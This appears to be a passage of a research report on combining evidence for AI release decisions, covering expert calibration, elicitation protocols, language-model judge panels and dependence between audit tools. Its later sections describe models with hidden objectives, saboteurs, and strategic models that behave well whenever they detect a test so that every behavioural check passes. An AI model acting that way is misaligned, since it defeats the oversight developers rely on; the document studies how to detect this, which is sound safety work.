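Equal weights are safer when the seeds are few, closely related or unlike the real question, or when the people who built the tools had access to the seeds. They are also safer when the best sources have similar scores, because performance weights would then mostly reflect luck. Cooke and colleagues found that, on new questions, performance weights improved most on equal weights in panels where the best expert was well calibrated. The performance-weighted pool typically scored 2.1 times as high as the equally weighted pool where that expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 times as high in other panels.

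A simple check is to remove each seed in turn and recalculate the pool. Cooke and Goossens did this for the rent forecasts. For eight of the 16 seeds, removing just that one changed the pool about as much as the experts differed from one another. Weights that depend so heavily on single questions are not a sound basis for a release decision. If the seeds are numerous and varied enough to pass this check, performance weights without a cutoff are a reasonable choice, since they did best in Calleo's simulations and do not make the result depend on one source.

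Before weighting sources equally, the developer should still use seeds to remove useless ones, since each useless source pulls the average back towards the prior. This takes far fewer seeds than ranking the good sources. With 20 independent seeds, half of them flawed, and a pass mark of 14, a tool that guesses at random passes about 6% of the time, while a tool that judges 80% of models correctly passes 91% of the time. With ten seeds and a pass mark of eight, the guessing tool passes about 5% of the time, but the good tool fails about a third of the time.

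## Overconfidence in expert judgment and ways to reduce it

The developer in the invented example knows every source's error rates and can calculate the answer, but in practice someone usually has to judge what the results mean. For example, a researcher in Anthropic's blind audit had to estimate from transcripts the probability that each model was a saboteur. Someone also has to judge how well error rates measured on model organisms apply to a natural flaw. If these people are overconfident, meaning more certain than their accuracy justifies, even a good pooling formula will combine exaggerated numbers. A language model making these judgments can be overconfident too.

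### How often confident experts are right

*Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) examined 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts in 49 studies that used Cooke's classical model. The true values clustered at the extreme ends of the experts' distributions, which means that many of their 90% intervals (ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value) were too narrow. Underconfidence was relatively rare.

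The paper gives full results for one panel of 20 specialists, who in 2018 answered 16 questions about ice sheets. Between 54% and 60% of their 320 intervals contained the true value. The exact share is uncertain because 19 values fell so close to the end of an interval that rounding hides whether they were inside it. One expert's intervals contained the true value on 14 or 15 of the 16 questions, and another's on three or four.

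In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) reports that only 140 of 530 experts (26%) in 49 studies passed a calibration test that a calibrated expert should fail about one time in 20. In *A study of expert overconfidence*, Lin and Bier (2008) analysed about 5,000 intervals from older studies and found significant differences in overconfidence between studies and between experts in the same study.

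Most safety claims are yes-or-no claims, so evidence on yes-or-no judgments is more relevant. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials at four defence colleges. The officials, who came from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, estimated the chance that statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. The table compares them with 775 people recruited online, who took the same survey as one group of officials, and with volunteers who answered different questions in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament.

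| Stated probability | True, for officials | True, for people recruited online | True, for tournament forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The statements that the officials thought more likely were true more often, so they did know something. But they were so overconfident that their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. Friedman calculated that 96% of them would have done better if they had made every judgment less certain.

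Raising the officials' odds to a power below 1, the reverse of extremising, shows how large a correction their probabilities needed. A power of 0.15 turns 80%, 90% and 95% into 55%, 58% and 61%, close to the 55%, 57% and 62% of those statements that were true. The same power turns 10% into 42%, but only 32% of the statements the officials gave a 10% chance were true. So they were more overconfident when they believed a statement than when they doubted it. A developer could guard against this by asking half the reviewers for the probability that a model has a hidden objective and the other half for the probability that it has none.

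Experts are not always overconfident. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident. They made those forecasts as part of their job, whereas the officials answered a survey from intuition. A careful safety review may therefore be better calibrated than the survey suggests.

*The case for overconfidence is overstated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the argument that people give narrow intervals because wide ones are seldom useful. For example, a dinner guest says "5:30ish" rather than "between 5 and 8". The obvious reply is that someone who asks for a 90% interval wants a wide one. The argument also does not easily explain the officials' errors, because they were answering yes-or-no questions, which have no interval to narrow.

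### Status, self-rated knowledge and certainty

Choosing the most eminent experts does not solve the problem. Cooke wrote in the magazine Resources that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status. Williams and colleagues describe a test in which Cooke weighted experts by how often other panel members had cited their papers. These weights did worse than the classical model's.

Experts' ratings of their own knowledge can mislead too. Williams and colleagues asked three specialists to rate their knowledge of an existing diagnostic test for motor neurone disease and of a new one. The specialist who rated their knowledge of both tests highest did worst on all three accuracy scores, and the one who gave the lowest ratings did best. Three people are too few to establish a pattern, but Friedman similarly found that the officials who were more certain on average were less accurate.

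McAndrew and colleagues cite several studies in which experts forecast more accurately than novices, but add that large crowds of novices can rival panels of experts. Even experts who know a subject well may not know how often they are wrong about it, because that is a separate skill.

Feedback may explain why calibration differs so much between professions. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) describes research by Shanteau, who found good calibration mainly among experts whose work regularly gives them detailed feedback on their mistakes. Expert bridge players, for example, get feedback after every hand and analyse it closely, while many other professionals with long experience rarely learn how often they were wrong.

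### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Three common protocols try to improve a panel's judgment by controlling when its members learn one another's views.

In a Delphi exercise, each expert first answers alone. The organisers then send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, often with the experts' reasons. The experts revise their answers, and the process repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers are close together. The experts never need to meet, so no one has to contradict a senior colleague in person.

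If the experts still disagree, their final answers need to be combined. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) proposes a Bayesian method for doing this within a Delphi exercise. On data from 45 older classical-model panels, the method usually scored better than a randomly chosen expert, equal weights or the classical model, though its advantage was weakest over the classical model. Those panels were not Delphi exercises, so the results are evidence for the formula but not for the rounds of feedback.

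The IDEA protocol has four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first researches the question and privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a probability that the range contains the truth. The experts then see one another's answers without names and discuss why they differ. A facilitator helps them clear up misunderstandings but does not press them to agree. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically, often with equal weights.

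Asking for the lowest and highest values first should discourage experts from settling on a best guess and adding a little on each side. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* tested this by having people construct an interval before giving their best judgment. The method had no significant overall effect in eight of nine statistical tests, and the order of the questions did not affect the calibration of the intervals. Any improvement from the IDEA protocol therefore probably comes from the discussion, the second estimate or the pooling.

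In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a group of experts agrees on a single probability distribution. The organisers first train the experts in probability and give them a practice problem. The experts then declare their interests, expertise and evidence, and each privately gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and quartiles, the values that divide the distribution into quarters. The organisers fit a distribution to each expert's numbers and show the group all of them. After discussion, the experts agree on what a rational, impartial observer who had heard everything would believe. Finally, the facilitator explains what the agreed distribution implies, and the group can revise it.

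When Williams and colleagues compared SHELF with the classical model and equal weights, SHELF did best on two of the three scores, but the classical model had the most accurate medians, with an error score of 14.7 against 18.8 for SHELF and 26.6 for equal weights. The comparison favoured SHELF in one respect, because the experts had already answered the ten questions alone before using it. The researchers could not run a Delphi exercise with the same three experts, so the study does not show whether meeting in person helped.

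### Group discussion and mathematical pooling

Discussion can correct mistakes that a formula cannot detect. Four of the ten questions in the SHELF study asked for a number of people out of 100,000 instead of a percentage, and one expert's answers to these were very different from the others'. When the three experts discussed the questions, their views moved closer together. The equal-weight average had included the unusual answers, which made its distributions very wide. In a safety review, discussion might similarly reveal that one reviewer knows of a fault in a probe's test data, which the others could not learn from a weighted average of the reviewers' probabilities.

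But a discussion cannot supply information that nobody in the group has. On two other questions, all three experts' answers were too high. After reconsidering the period the questions covered, the group moved closer to the truth but still overestimated both. The SHELF distributions were also narrower than the mathematical pools, and Williams and colleagues say this could reflect either real knowledge or overconfidence.

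Discussion can also make a group's errors worse. Friedman cites research showing that groups can suppress unusual views and move towards more extreme positions, and that individual biases often persist in groups. Suppose three reviewers privately estimate the probability that a model has a hidden objective at 5%, 10% and 40%, then all say 10% after a meeting, which lowers the average from 18% to 10%. This is an improvement if the third reviewer had misread a transcript, but not if they gave in to a manager. The developer should keep both sets of estimates and ask anyone who changed their answer to write down why.

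Mathematically pooling experts' judgments is a simpler way to reduce overconfidence. When experts are overconfident in different directions, averaging their probabilities produces a wider distribution than most of them gave individually. Only 26% of experts in the 49 studies passed the calibration test, but the equal-weight average passed in 47 of the studies.

The organisers should average the experts' probabilities rather than the ends of their intervals. Suppose one expert's 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another's runs from 10 to 11. Averaging their probabilities gives a distribution that covers both ranges. Averaging the ends of the intervals gives a range from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's interval but covers values neither thought likely. Pools that averaged the experts' quantiles in this way failed the calibration test in 28 of the 49 studies.

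Averaging best guesses can also go badly wrong. In an example from Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their pooled distributions was close to 200. Across 570 predictions, the average of the experts' medians typically had errors about 46% larger than the median of an equal-weight pool of their distributions. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that some expert errors are very large, so an average of best guesses may not stabilise as more experts are added.

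No form of averaging removes an error that most of the panel shares. On one of the ice-sheet questions, 18 of the 20 experts put their 95% quantile at or below the true value. One way to look for shared errors is to appoint critics. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, point out that developers have a motive to conclude that their own system is safe, and recommend that critics inside and outside the company search the argument for flaws. Their example is an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. A reviewer attributed the finding partly to the lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

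The evidence favours having experts make private estimates, hold a discussion, and then make new private estimates, which the organisers average. This order lets the panel share information without forcing agreement. The recommendation is a reasonable inference from tests of the separate parts, but those tests do not show how well the whole procedure works for AI safety.

### Training, teams and feedback

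Forecasting tournaments give participants many questions that soon have clear answers, which most safety reviewers don't get. In the Good Judgment Project's experiments, training in probability and working in teams both improved accuracy. In the tournament data that Satopää and colleagues used, forecasters knew that the organisers would score their accuracy, and leaderboards showed the 20 best scores. These conditions probably help explain why tournament forecasters were better calibrated than the officials, though the two groups also answered different questions.

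Even a little feedback can help. Friedman randomly assigned 689 officials to read a short explanation of how overconfident earlier participants had been, which took about two minutes on average. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who did not read it. Lower scores are better, and both groups did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question.

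Experts get almost no feedback on their estimates of rare catastrophes. Suppose a reviewer gives each of 20 models a 1% chance of causing a serious incident within a year, when the true chance is 3%. If incidents are independent across models, there is a 54% chance that none of the models causes one, compared with 82% if the reviewer were right. A year without incidents would therefore do little to show whether the estimate was correct. Estimates of whether a model has a hidden objective are even harder to check, because the model might keep it hidden for as long as it is in use.

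Model organisms can provide some of the missing feedback. A developer could give reviewers test results for a mix of flawed and clean models, ask for the probability that each model is flawed, and then reveal the answers. The developer could also use the reviewers' results to correct their later estimates. Suppose a reviewer's log-odds typically move twice as far from the prior as they should. The developer would then halve the shift in log-odds. If the prior probability of a hidden objective is 5%, this changes an estimate of 1% to 2.3% and an estimate of 40% to 16%.

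This training would show reviewers how often they misread evidence about planted flaws, but not about natural ones. Feedback from easy cases could even make them too confident about hard ones.

### A Delphi panel of language models

Barrett and colleagues needed probabilities for individual steps in a safety case and wanted a method that others could repeat. They ran a Delphi exercise with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, instead of human experts.

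The copies were assigned 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst, and run with a setting that made their answers more varied. Each copy received a description of a possible event and gave its probability. If the standard deviation of the answers was 10 percentage points or more, the copies received a summary of the round and answered again, for up to five rounds. The final figure was an average weighted toward copies whose answers had changed less between rounds.

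The researchers tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All the questions appeared after 1 December 2023, later than the model's knowledge cutoff in October 2023, and had known answers by the time of the test. The panel's probabilities were less extreme and better calibrated than those of the site's forecasters. The researchers thought the comparison put the panel at a disadvantage, because the human forecasters could sometimes use more than six months of news from after the model's cutoff.

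This evidence is encouraging but limited. A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much, for example by always giving the share of similar questions that turned out to be true. The weighting also rewards copies for consistency, even if they are consistently wrong. Answers were somewhat more likely to be wrong on questions where the copies disagreed more, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

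The researchers then asked the panel about eight defeaters (specific reasons to doubt a safety case about cyberattacks). The panel gave a 71% chance that cyber risks may outpace monitoring, 67% that developers have incentives not to shut a system down, and 19% that models scheme and get around fine-tuning. Over ten runs, the standard deviation of each estimate was between 4 and 7 percentage points.

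These small deviations show that the method gives repeatable answers, but the answers could still be wrong, because copies of one model can repeat the same mistake. Seven of the eight estimates fell between 62% and 73%, although the doubts ranged from biased evaluators to undisclosed attacks, so the panel may have been unable to distinguish well between them. Barrett and colleagues expected further work on the safety case to remove or reduce most of the doubts, and they suggested combining language models with human experts. Until someone has checked such a panel on safety questions with known answers, its figures are better suited to deciding which doubts to investigate first than to deciding whether to release a model.

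### Calibration on AI safety questions

Newer language models are far more capable than GPT-4o-mini but can still be badly overconfident. *CausalDS* (2026) tested 12 models on data-analysis tasks that included estimating the size of a causal effect with a 95% interval. Every model did worst on interval calibration. The 95% intervals from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra contained the true value only 46% of the time.

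In 72% of the misses, the model's estimate was within 25% of the true value, but the interval was too narrow to include it. This kind of overconfidence is relatively easy to correct, because wider intervals would fix many of the errors. But the test involved data analysis, not forecasting or safety, so it does not show how much to widen an AI judge's interval for how often a model sabotages its work.

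Very little direct evidence exists about calibration on AI safety questions. In Anthropic's blind audit, the researcher gave each of the three saboteurs a probability above 97% and was right every time. But someone who was right only 60% of the time at that level of confidence would still get all three right about 22% of the time. The study of natural behaviour by Karvonen and colleagues had many more cases, but its main score measured only how well Claude Opus 4.8 ranked true claims above false ones. Halving every probability would have left that score unchanged, so it doesn't measure calibration.

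The expectation that safety reviewers will be overconfident therefore rests mostly on evidence from other fields. It is reasonable, since reviewers seldom learn whether they were right, but the size of their error is unknown. Errors like the officials' would justify sharply reducing the reviewers' confidence, whereas errors like the Canadian analysts' would justify increasing it. A developer should measure its own reviewers' calibration on models with known flaws before choosing a correction. Without that measurement, it can at least test whether a release decision would stay the same if the reviewers' estimates were half as far from the prior in log-odds.

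## Dependence between sources

The multiplicative pool's 16.5% probability of a hidden objective is valid only if the four sources err independently. The activation probe and the activation readout both use the same activations from inside the model, and the audit and the red team both depend on the model misbehaving during a test. Either pair could therefore be wrong for the same reason, and when sources share errors, several verdicts can provide little more evidence than one.

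### Agreement from accuracy and agreement from shared errors

Accurate sources often agree because they are right. In the earlier table of two tests on 1,000 models, half of them flawed, the tests gave the same verdict on 680 models. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.36, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. This correlation came entirely from the tests responding to the same flaws, since their errors were independent. Among the flawed models, the second test flagged 80% of those the first had flagged and 80% of those the first had missed.

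Dependence between sources changes how the developer should combine their results only if it remains once whether the model is flawed is known. This conditional dependence has to be measured separately among flawed models and sound ones. Two flags are weaker evidence of a flaw when both tools raise false alarms about the same sound models than when their errors are independent, and two clean results are less reassuring when both tests miss the same flawed models.

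Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites correlations between experts' judgments of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures don't measure how redundant the experts were, because they mix shared accuracy with shared error. A low correlation is also ambiguous, because in the paper's model two experts who use the same information become less correlated as their judgments become noisier. The weak correlation between the probe and the readouts on Claude Mythos Preview could therefore mean that they supply separate evidence, or only that one of them is unreliable.

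### The effective number of sources

Suppose n sources each estimate the share of tasks that a model sabotages. Each source's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two sources have correlation r. The average of the n estimates then has an error variance of

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n

An average of m independent sources would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of sources:

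m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied how many independent sources, m, are worth as much as n sources whose normally distributed errors have correlation r. Every source counts in full if r is 0, and all of them together count as one if r is 1. As n grows, m approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. With a correlation of 0.5, ten sources are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are worth slightly less than two. Clemen and Winkler called such upper limits "remarkably low".

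By this formula, a less accurate source is worth adding if its errors are different enough from the other sources' errors. Broomell and Budescu describe Hogarth's related finding that an expert who lowers the group's average correlation can be more valuable than one with a better individual record.

The effective number of sources, m, is also the exponent to use for extremising. If the sources are equally informative and their scores follow normal distributions with a common correlation r, Bayes' rule takes the factor by which the logarithmic pool multiplies the prior odds and raises it to the power m. With r = 0.3, the developer's four sources count as 2.1 independent ones, and the probability of a hidden objective is 9.5%. As r rises from 0 to 1, this probability falls from 16.5% to 6.8%. But a single correlation doesn't show which sources share mistakes, and in this example that matters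 more than the average correlation.

### Weights for two correlated sources

When two sources differ in accuracy, their correlation also affects how much weight each should get. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, developed a method for normally distributed errors. If the sources are unbiased, with error sizes (standard deviations) σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation r, the most accurate weighted average has

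w₁ = (σ₂² − rσ₁σ₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

w₂ = 1 − w₁

If two sources have error sizes of 1 and 2 and their errors are uncorrelated, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. With a correlation of 0.6, w₁ rises to (4 − 1.2)/(1 + 4 − 2.4), or 1.08, and w₂ falls to −0.08. The second weight is negative whenever the correlation exceeds the smaller error size divided by the larger, which is 0.5 here.

A negative weight on the less accurate source makes sense because a shared error tends to move that source further. If the better source estimates 10 and the worse one 14, a shared error has probably pushed both up, so the weighted estimate is 9.7, which is below both.

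These weights reduce the error variance only slightly, from 1 for the better source alone to 0.985. If the true correlation is 0.4 instead of 0.6, the same weights raise the variance to 1.05, and the developer would have done better to ignore the second source. *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts* (Winkler and Clemen, 1992) reports that weights adjusted for accuracy and dependence tend to perform poorly in practice, partly because the estimated weights are unstable. A negative weight in a linear pool can also produce a probability below zero. With a handful of test cases, dropping a redundant source is usually safer than giving it a negative weight.

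### The example with shared errors

The developer's four verdicts had likelihood ratios of 0.42 for the clean audit, 0.56 for the clean red team, and 4 for each activation tool's flag. The table shows how the posterior probability changes with the assumed dependence when the verdicts and the 5% prior stay the same.

| Assumption | Likelihood ratios multiplied | Probability of a hidden objective |
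|---|---|---|
| All four sources err independently | 0.42 × 0.56 × 4 × 4 | 16.5% |
| The two activation tools are one source | 0.42 × 0.56 × 4 | 4.7% |
| The two clean results share a blind spot and count once, at the audit's strength | 0.42 × 4 × 4 | 26% |
| Both pairs count once | 0.42 × 4 | 8.1% |
| The two clean results carry no information | 4 × 4 | 46% |

Counting the two flags as one is exactly right if the readout flags a model only when the probe does. Both tools would then flag 40% of models with a hidden objective and 10% of models without one, so two flags would have the same likelihood ratio as one.

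Correcting for dependence can raise or lower the estimated probability. Correcting only for overlap between the activation tools gives a probability slightly below the prior, while correcting only for overlap between the behavioural tests gives one five times as high. A developer who wants to release the model could honestly believe that the activation tools overlap and not think to check whether the behavioural tests do too. The developer should therefore decide which sources to group together before seeing any of their results.

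### Measured dependence among language-model judges

The best data on dependence in AI testing come from language models that judge text, a job they also do in automated audits. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that 100 human annotators chose most often counted as correct.

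The nine judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.391, which made the judges equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. In Kohli's simulation, independent judges with the same individual error patterns reached about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

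Kohli tested whether ambiguous sentences explained the shared mistakes by grouping the items by how much the human annotators disagreed. Disagreement accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between 72% and 94%. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones. But items can be hard for language models without being hard for people, so the study does not establish why the models made the same mistakes.

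Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested a panel of 32 models on three tasks of 1,000 items each. Measured by right and wrong answers, the panel was worth between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes. Measured by how closely its mix of answers matched the mix among 100 people, it was worth between 2.3 and 3.75 randomly drawn human answers. An effective number of judges therefore applies only to the kind of error used to calculate it.

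Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompt styles each, on choosing the better of two replies. On 1,133 pairs of replies, the average error correlation was 0.206, making the ten judges equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93% on a subset of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making the three equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges.

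Mixing model families did little to reduce dependence between judges. In Kohli's panel, pairs of judges from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93. Hossain and colleagues found that models from the same family made more similar errors on one dataset and less similar errors on another.

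Changing the prompt did not make the judges more independent. Kohli's panel was equivalent to 2.17 independent judges after the prompt was reworded and 2.15 with the answer options reversed. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the number to 1.94. On their main dataset, Hossain and colleagues found no difference in correlation between judges given the same style of prompt and judges given different styles.

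Adding weaker models to a panel can make the judges less dependent on each other, but it does not always make the verdict more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six frontier ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.88 to 3.83. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second dataset, where the judges were less accurate, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. The best replacements raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and made the panel's errors more varied. A panel picked from thousands of candidates will tend to do better on the items used to pick it than on new ones, so the real gain may be smaller.

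The average correlation can also miss the most dangerous kind of shared error, because the failure of one part of a panel can make the whole panel look more diverse. Hossain and colleagues changed the reference answers on up to 20% of pairs so that a group of judges with the same bias would be wrong together. The correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which implied an increase from 3.4 to 6.0 independent judges, even though the majority became less reliable.

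None of the judges in these studies had to detect sabotage or a hidden objective, so the developer should not assume that any panel is worth about two independent votes. But the results cast doubt on large panels of similar models. If the errors of the 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini in the Delphi exercise had a correlation of 0.4, the panel would have been worth 2.4 independent forecasters.

### Why separately built systems fail together

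Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a voting system accepts the majority's output. The method was expected to be very reliable if the programs failed independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of that assumption.

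Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million random inputs. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the versions had failed independently. One version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a version from California failed on all of them. If these two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input.

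The programmers had made similar mistakes without copying. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused these errors. They warned that the result might not apply to other programs, and critics objected to the use of students. Bishop (1995) adds in *Review of Software Design Diversity* that the logic of this particular program may have made simultaneous failures unusually common.

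Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how separate development could produce dependent failures. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Applied to AI testing, let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen tool of a certain kind misses the flaw in a particular model. Two such tools, built separately, both miss it with probability θ². Averaged over all flawed models,

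chance that both miss = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every flaw is equally hard to find. Suppose each tool misses 10% of the flaws in one half of the models and 90% in the other half. Each tool misses 50% overall, so if their misses were independent, 25% of flaws would be missed by both. The actual share is (1% + 81%)/2, or 41%, even though neither tool influences the other.

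Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions built by different methods. What is hard for one method may be easy for another, so the variance becomes a covariance:

chance that both miss = (average of θ₁) × (average of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

If the flaws that are easy for the first tool in the example to detect are hard for the second, and vice versa, only 9% of flaws escape both, fewer than if the tools missed flaws independently. Bishop describes an experiment on nuclear reactor software in which some pairs of faults behaved this way. One fault could only produce a false 1 and the other only a false 0, so the two programs containing them never failed on the same input.

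Redundancy still improved reliability in most of these experiments. Bishop reports that a vote among three versions failed about a quarter as often as a single version in one NASA experiment, and about a thirteenth as often in a later project with a better specification process. Judging by the models, AI testing would probably benefit more from adding a method that tends to miss different flaws than from having a second team build another probe.

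### Shared causes of error in AI testing

Tools that read the same activations can all miss a flaw that those activations do not represent clearly. They can also share false alarms. When a model processes a story about a deceptive machine, its activations may relate to deception, and a probe and a readout could both flag them as evidence that the model itself plans to deceive.

Tests that look unrelated can share errors if the same model grades them. One language model might score the audit's transcripts, grade a behavioural evaluation and check the readouts for suspicious content. If it mistakes subtle sabotage for an honest error, all three results will be clean. Using a different model as grader helps only if it makes different errors, and the judge studies give little reason to assume it will.

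When all the tools are tested on the same model organisms, their hit rates can share the same error. If planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones, every rate is too high, and multiplying four likelihood ratios compounds the error. Builders who improve their tools on the same organisms may also make the tools more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* analyses a similar trade-off, in which debugging makes each program more reliable but can reduce the diversity between programs.

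Evaluation awareness can affect every behavioural test at once. If a model behaves better whenever it detects signs of a test, a second audit or red team in which it also detects such signs adds little evidence to the first.

Training against a test weakens that test and any others that detect the same signs. Suppose a developer trains up to five versions of a model and stops when one passes the audit. If all five have a hidden objective and each has a separate 40% chance of passing, there is a 92% chance that at least one will pass. A sound model will almost always pass too, so the likelihood ratio of a clean audit rises from 0.42 to 0.92, which makes the audit result almost worthless as evidence. The developer can avoid this by keeping some tests out of both training and the choice between versions.

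### Models that behave strategically

An ordinary flawed model passes a test by accident, for example because the red team didn't think of the right question or the audit didn't create the right situation. These accidents are often unrelated, so the tests can look independent when the developer tries them on model organisms. A strategic model would avoid misbehaving whenever it detected signs of being tested, so its clean results would all have the same cause.

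When a model's behavior affects two tests, validation data can reveal the resulting dependence only if some models in the set behave that way and others don't. Adding more model organisms without the behavior would give a more precise estimate of how the test results correlate when it is absent, but not when it is present.

Suppose the audit and the red team err independently on ordinary flawed models, so both miss 20% of them (40% × 50%). Suppose also that 30% of models with a hidden objective behave strategically and pass both tests every time. Both tests then miss 44% of models with a hidden objective (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2). If the activation tools work as before, the probability of a hidden objective rises from 16.5% to 30%. The whole change comes from the assumed share of strategic models, which the developer cannot find in any table of past errors.

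Training model organisms to behave well when they recognise a test is worthwhile because it can expose a weakness that the sources share. But the result depends on the cues and tactics in the training data, and a model that developed its own strategy might use others. Tests on ordinary organisms can reveal dependence between two sources, but finding none doesn't establish that the sources would stay independent when facing a strategic model.

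### Estimating dependence in practice

The most direct method is to run two tools on the same test models and count how often each combination of results occurs. Here are invented counts for the activation tools on 100 models with a hidden objective and 100 without one.

| Result | Models with a hidden objective | Models without one |
|---|---|---|
| Both tools flag | 36 | 6 |
| Only the probe flags | 44 | 14 |
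| Only the readout flags | 4 | 4 |
| Neither flags | 16 | 76 |

The hit rates and false-alarm rates are the same as before, but two flags now have a likelihood ratio of 36/6, or 6, instead of 16. With the two clean results, the probability of a hidden objective is 6.9%. The developer can use this ratio without calculating a correlation.

The table's weakness is its small counts. Six joint false alarms in 100 models are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 13%, which puts the probability of a hidden objective between 3% and 17%. Even 100 clean controls, far more than the published audits have used, would show that the tools share false alarms but not how often. Four tools can produce 16 patterns of verdicts, so most cells in a full table would be nearly empty. Tabulating only pairs of tools whose errors have an obvious shared cause is more practical.

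Rare joint failures need even more data. If two tools each miss 5% of flaws and their misses are independent, both will miss the same flaw 0.25% of the time. To support a rate that low, the developer would need about 1,200 model organisms with no joint misses. Butler and Finelli similarly concluded, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that when software failures must be extremely rare, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separate versions fail independently. They did not find the other arguments for that assumption strong enough.

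A copula, a formula that joins the separate behaviour of several sources into a joint distribution, can fill some of the gaps. The developer chooses how strongly the sources are linked. The common Gaussian copula assumes each tool has a hidden score that follows a bell curve and flags a model when the score passes a threshold. The developer sets the thresholds to match the known hit rates and false-alarm rates, and the correlation between the scores controls how often the tools flag together. With a correlation of 0.5 in both groups of models, the probe and the readout both flag 37% of models with a hidden objective and 5.1% of those without one. This gives a likelihood ratio of 7.2 and an overall probability of 8.2%.

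A Gaussian copula needs only one correlation for each pair of tools, but someone still has to choose it. Other copulas with the same correlation give different answers. The Gaussian copula also makes extreme joint errors rare, which is a poor assumption if the concern is a single cause that defeats every tool. When there are no data, people can estimate the correlation themselves. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) found in *Assessing dependence* that direct estimates of a correlation varied less than estimates derived from other kinds of question. Averaging one person's answers from several methods could also improve accuracy.

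It takes less guesswork to bound the chance that two tools both flag a model. That chance cannot exceed the lower of their two flag rates. It is at least the product of the two rates if the developer also assumes that a flag from one tool does not make a flag from the other less likely. The two activation tools therefore both flag between 32% and 40% of models with a hidden objective and between 2% and 10% of models without one, which gives two flags a likelihood ratio between 3.2 and 20. Two flags could be weaker evidence than one, or stronger than two independent flags if the tools catch the same flawed models but raise separate false alarms.

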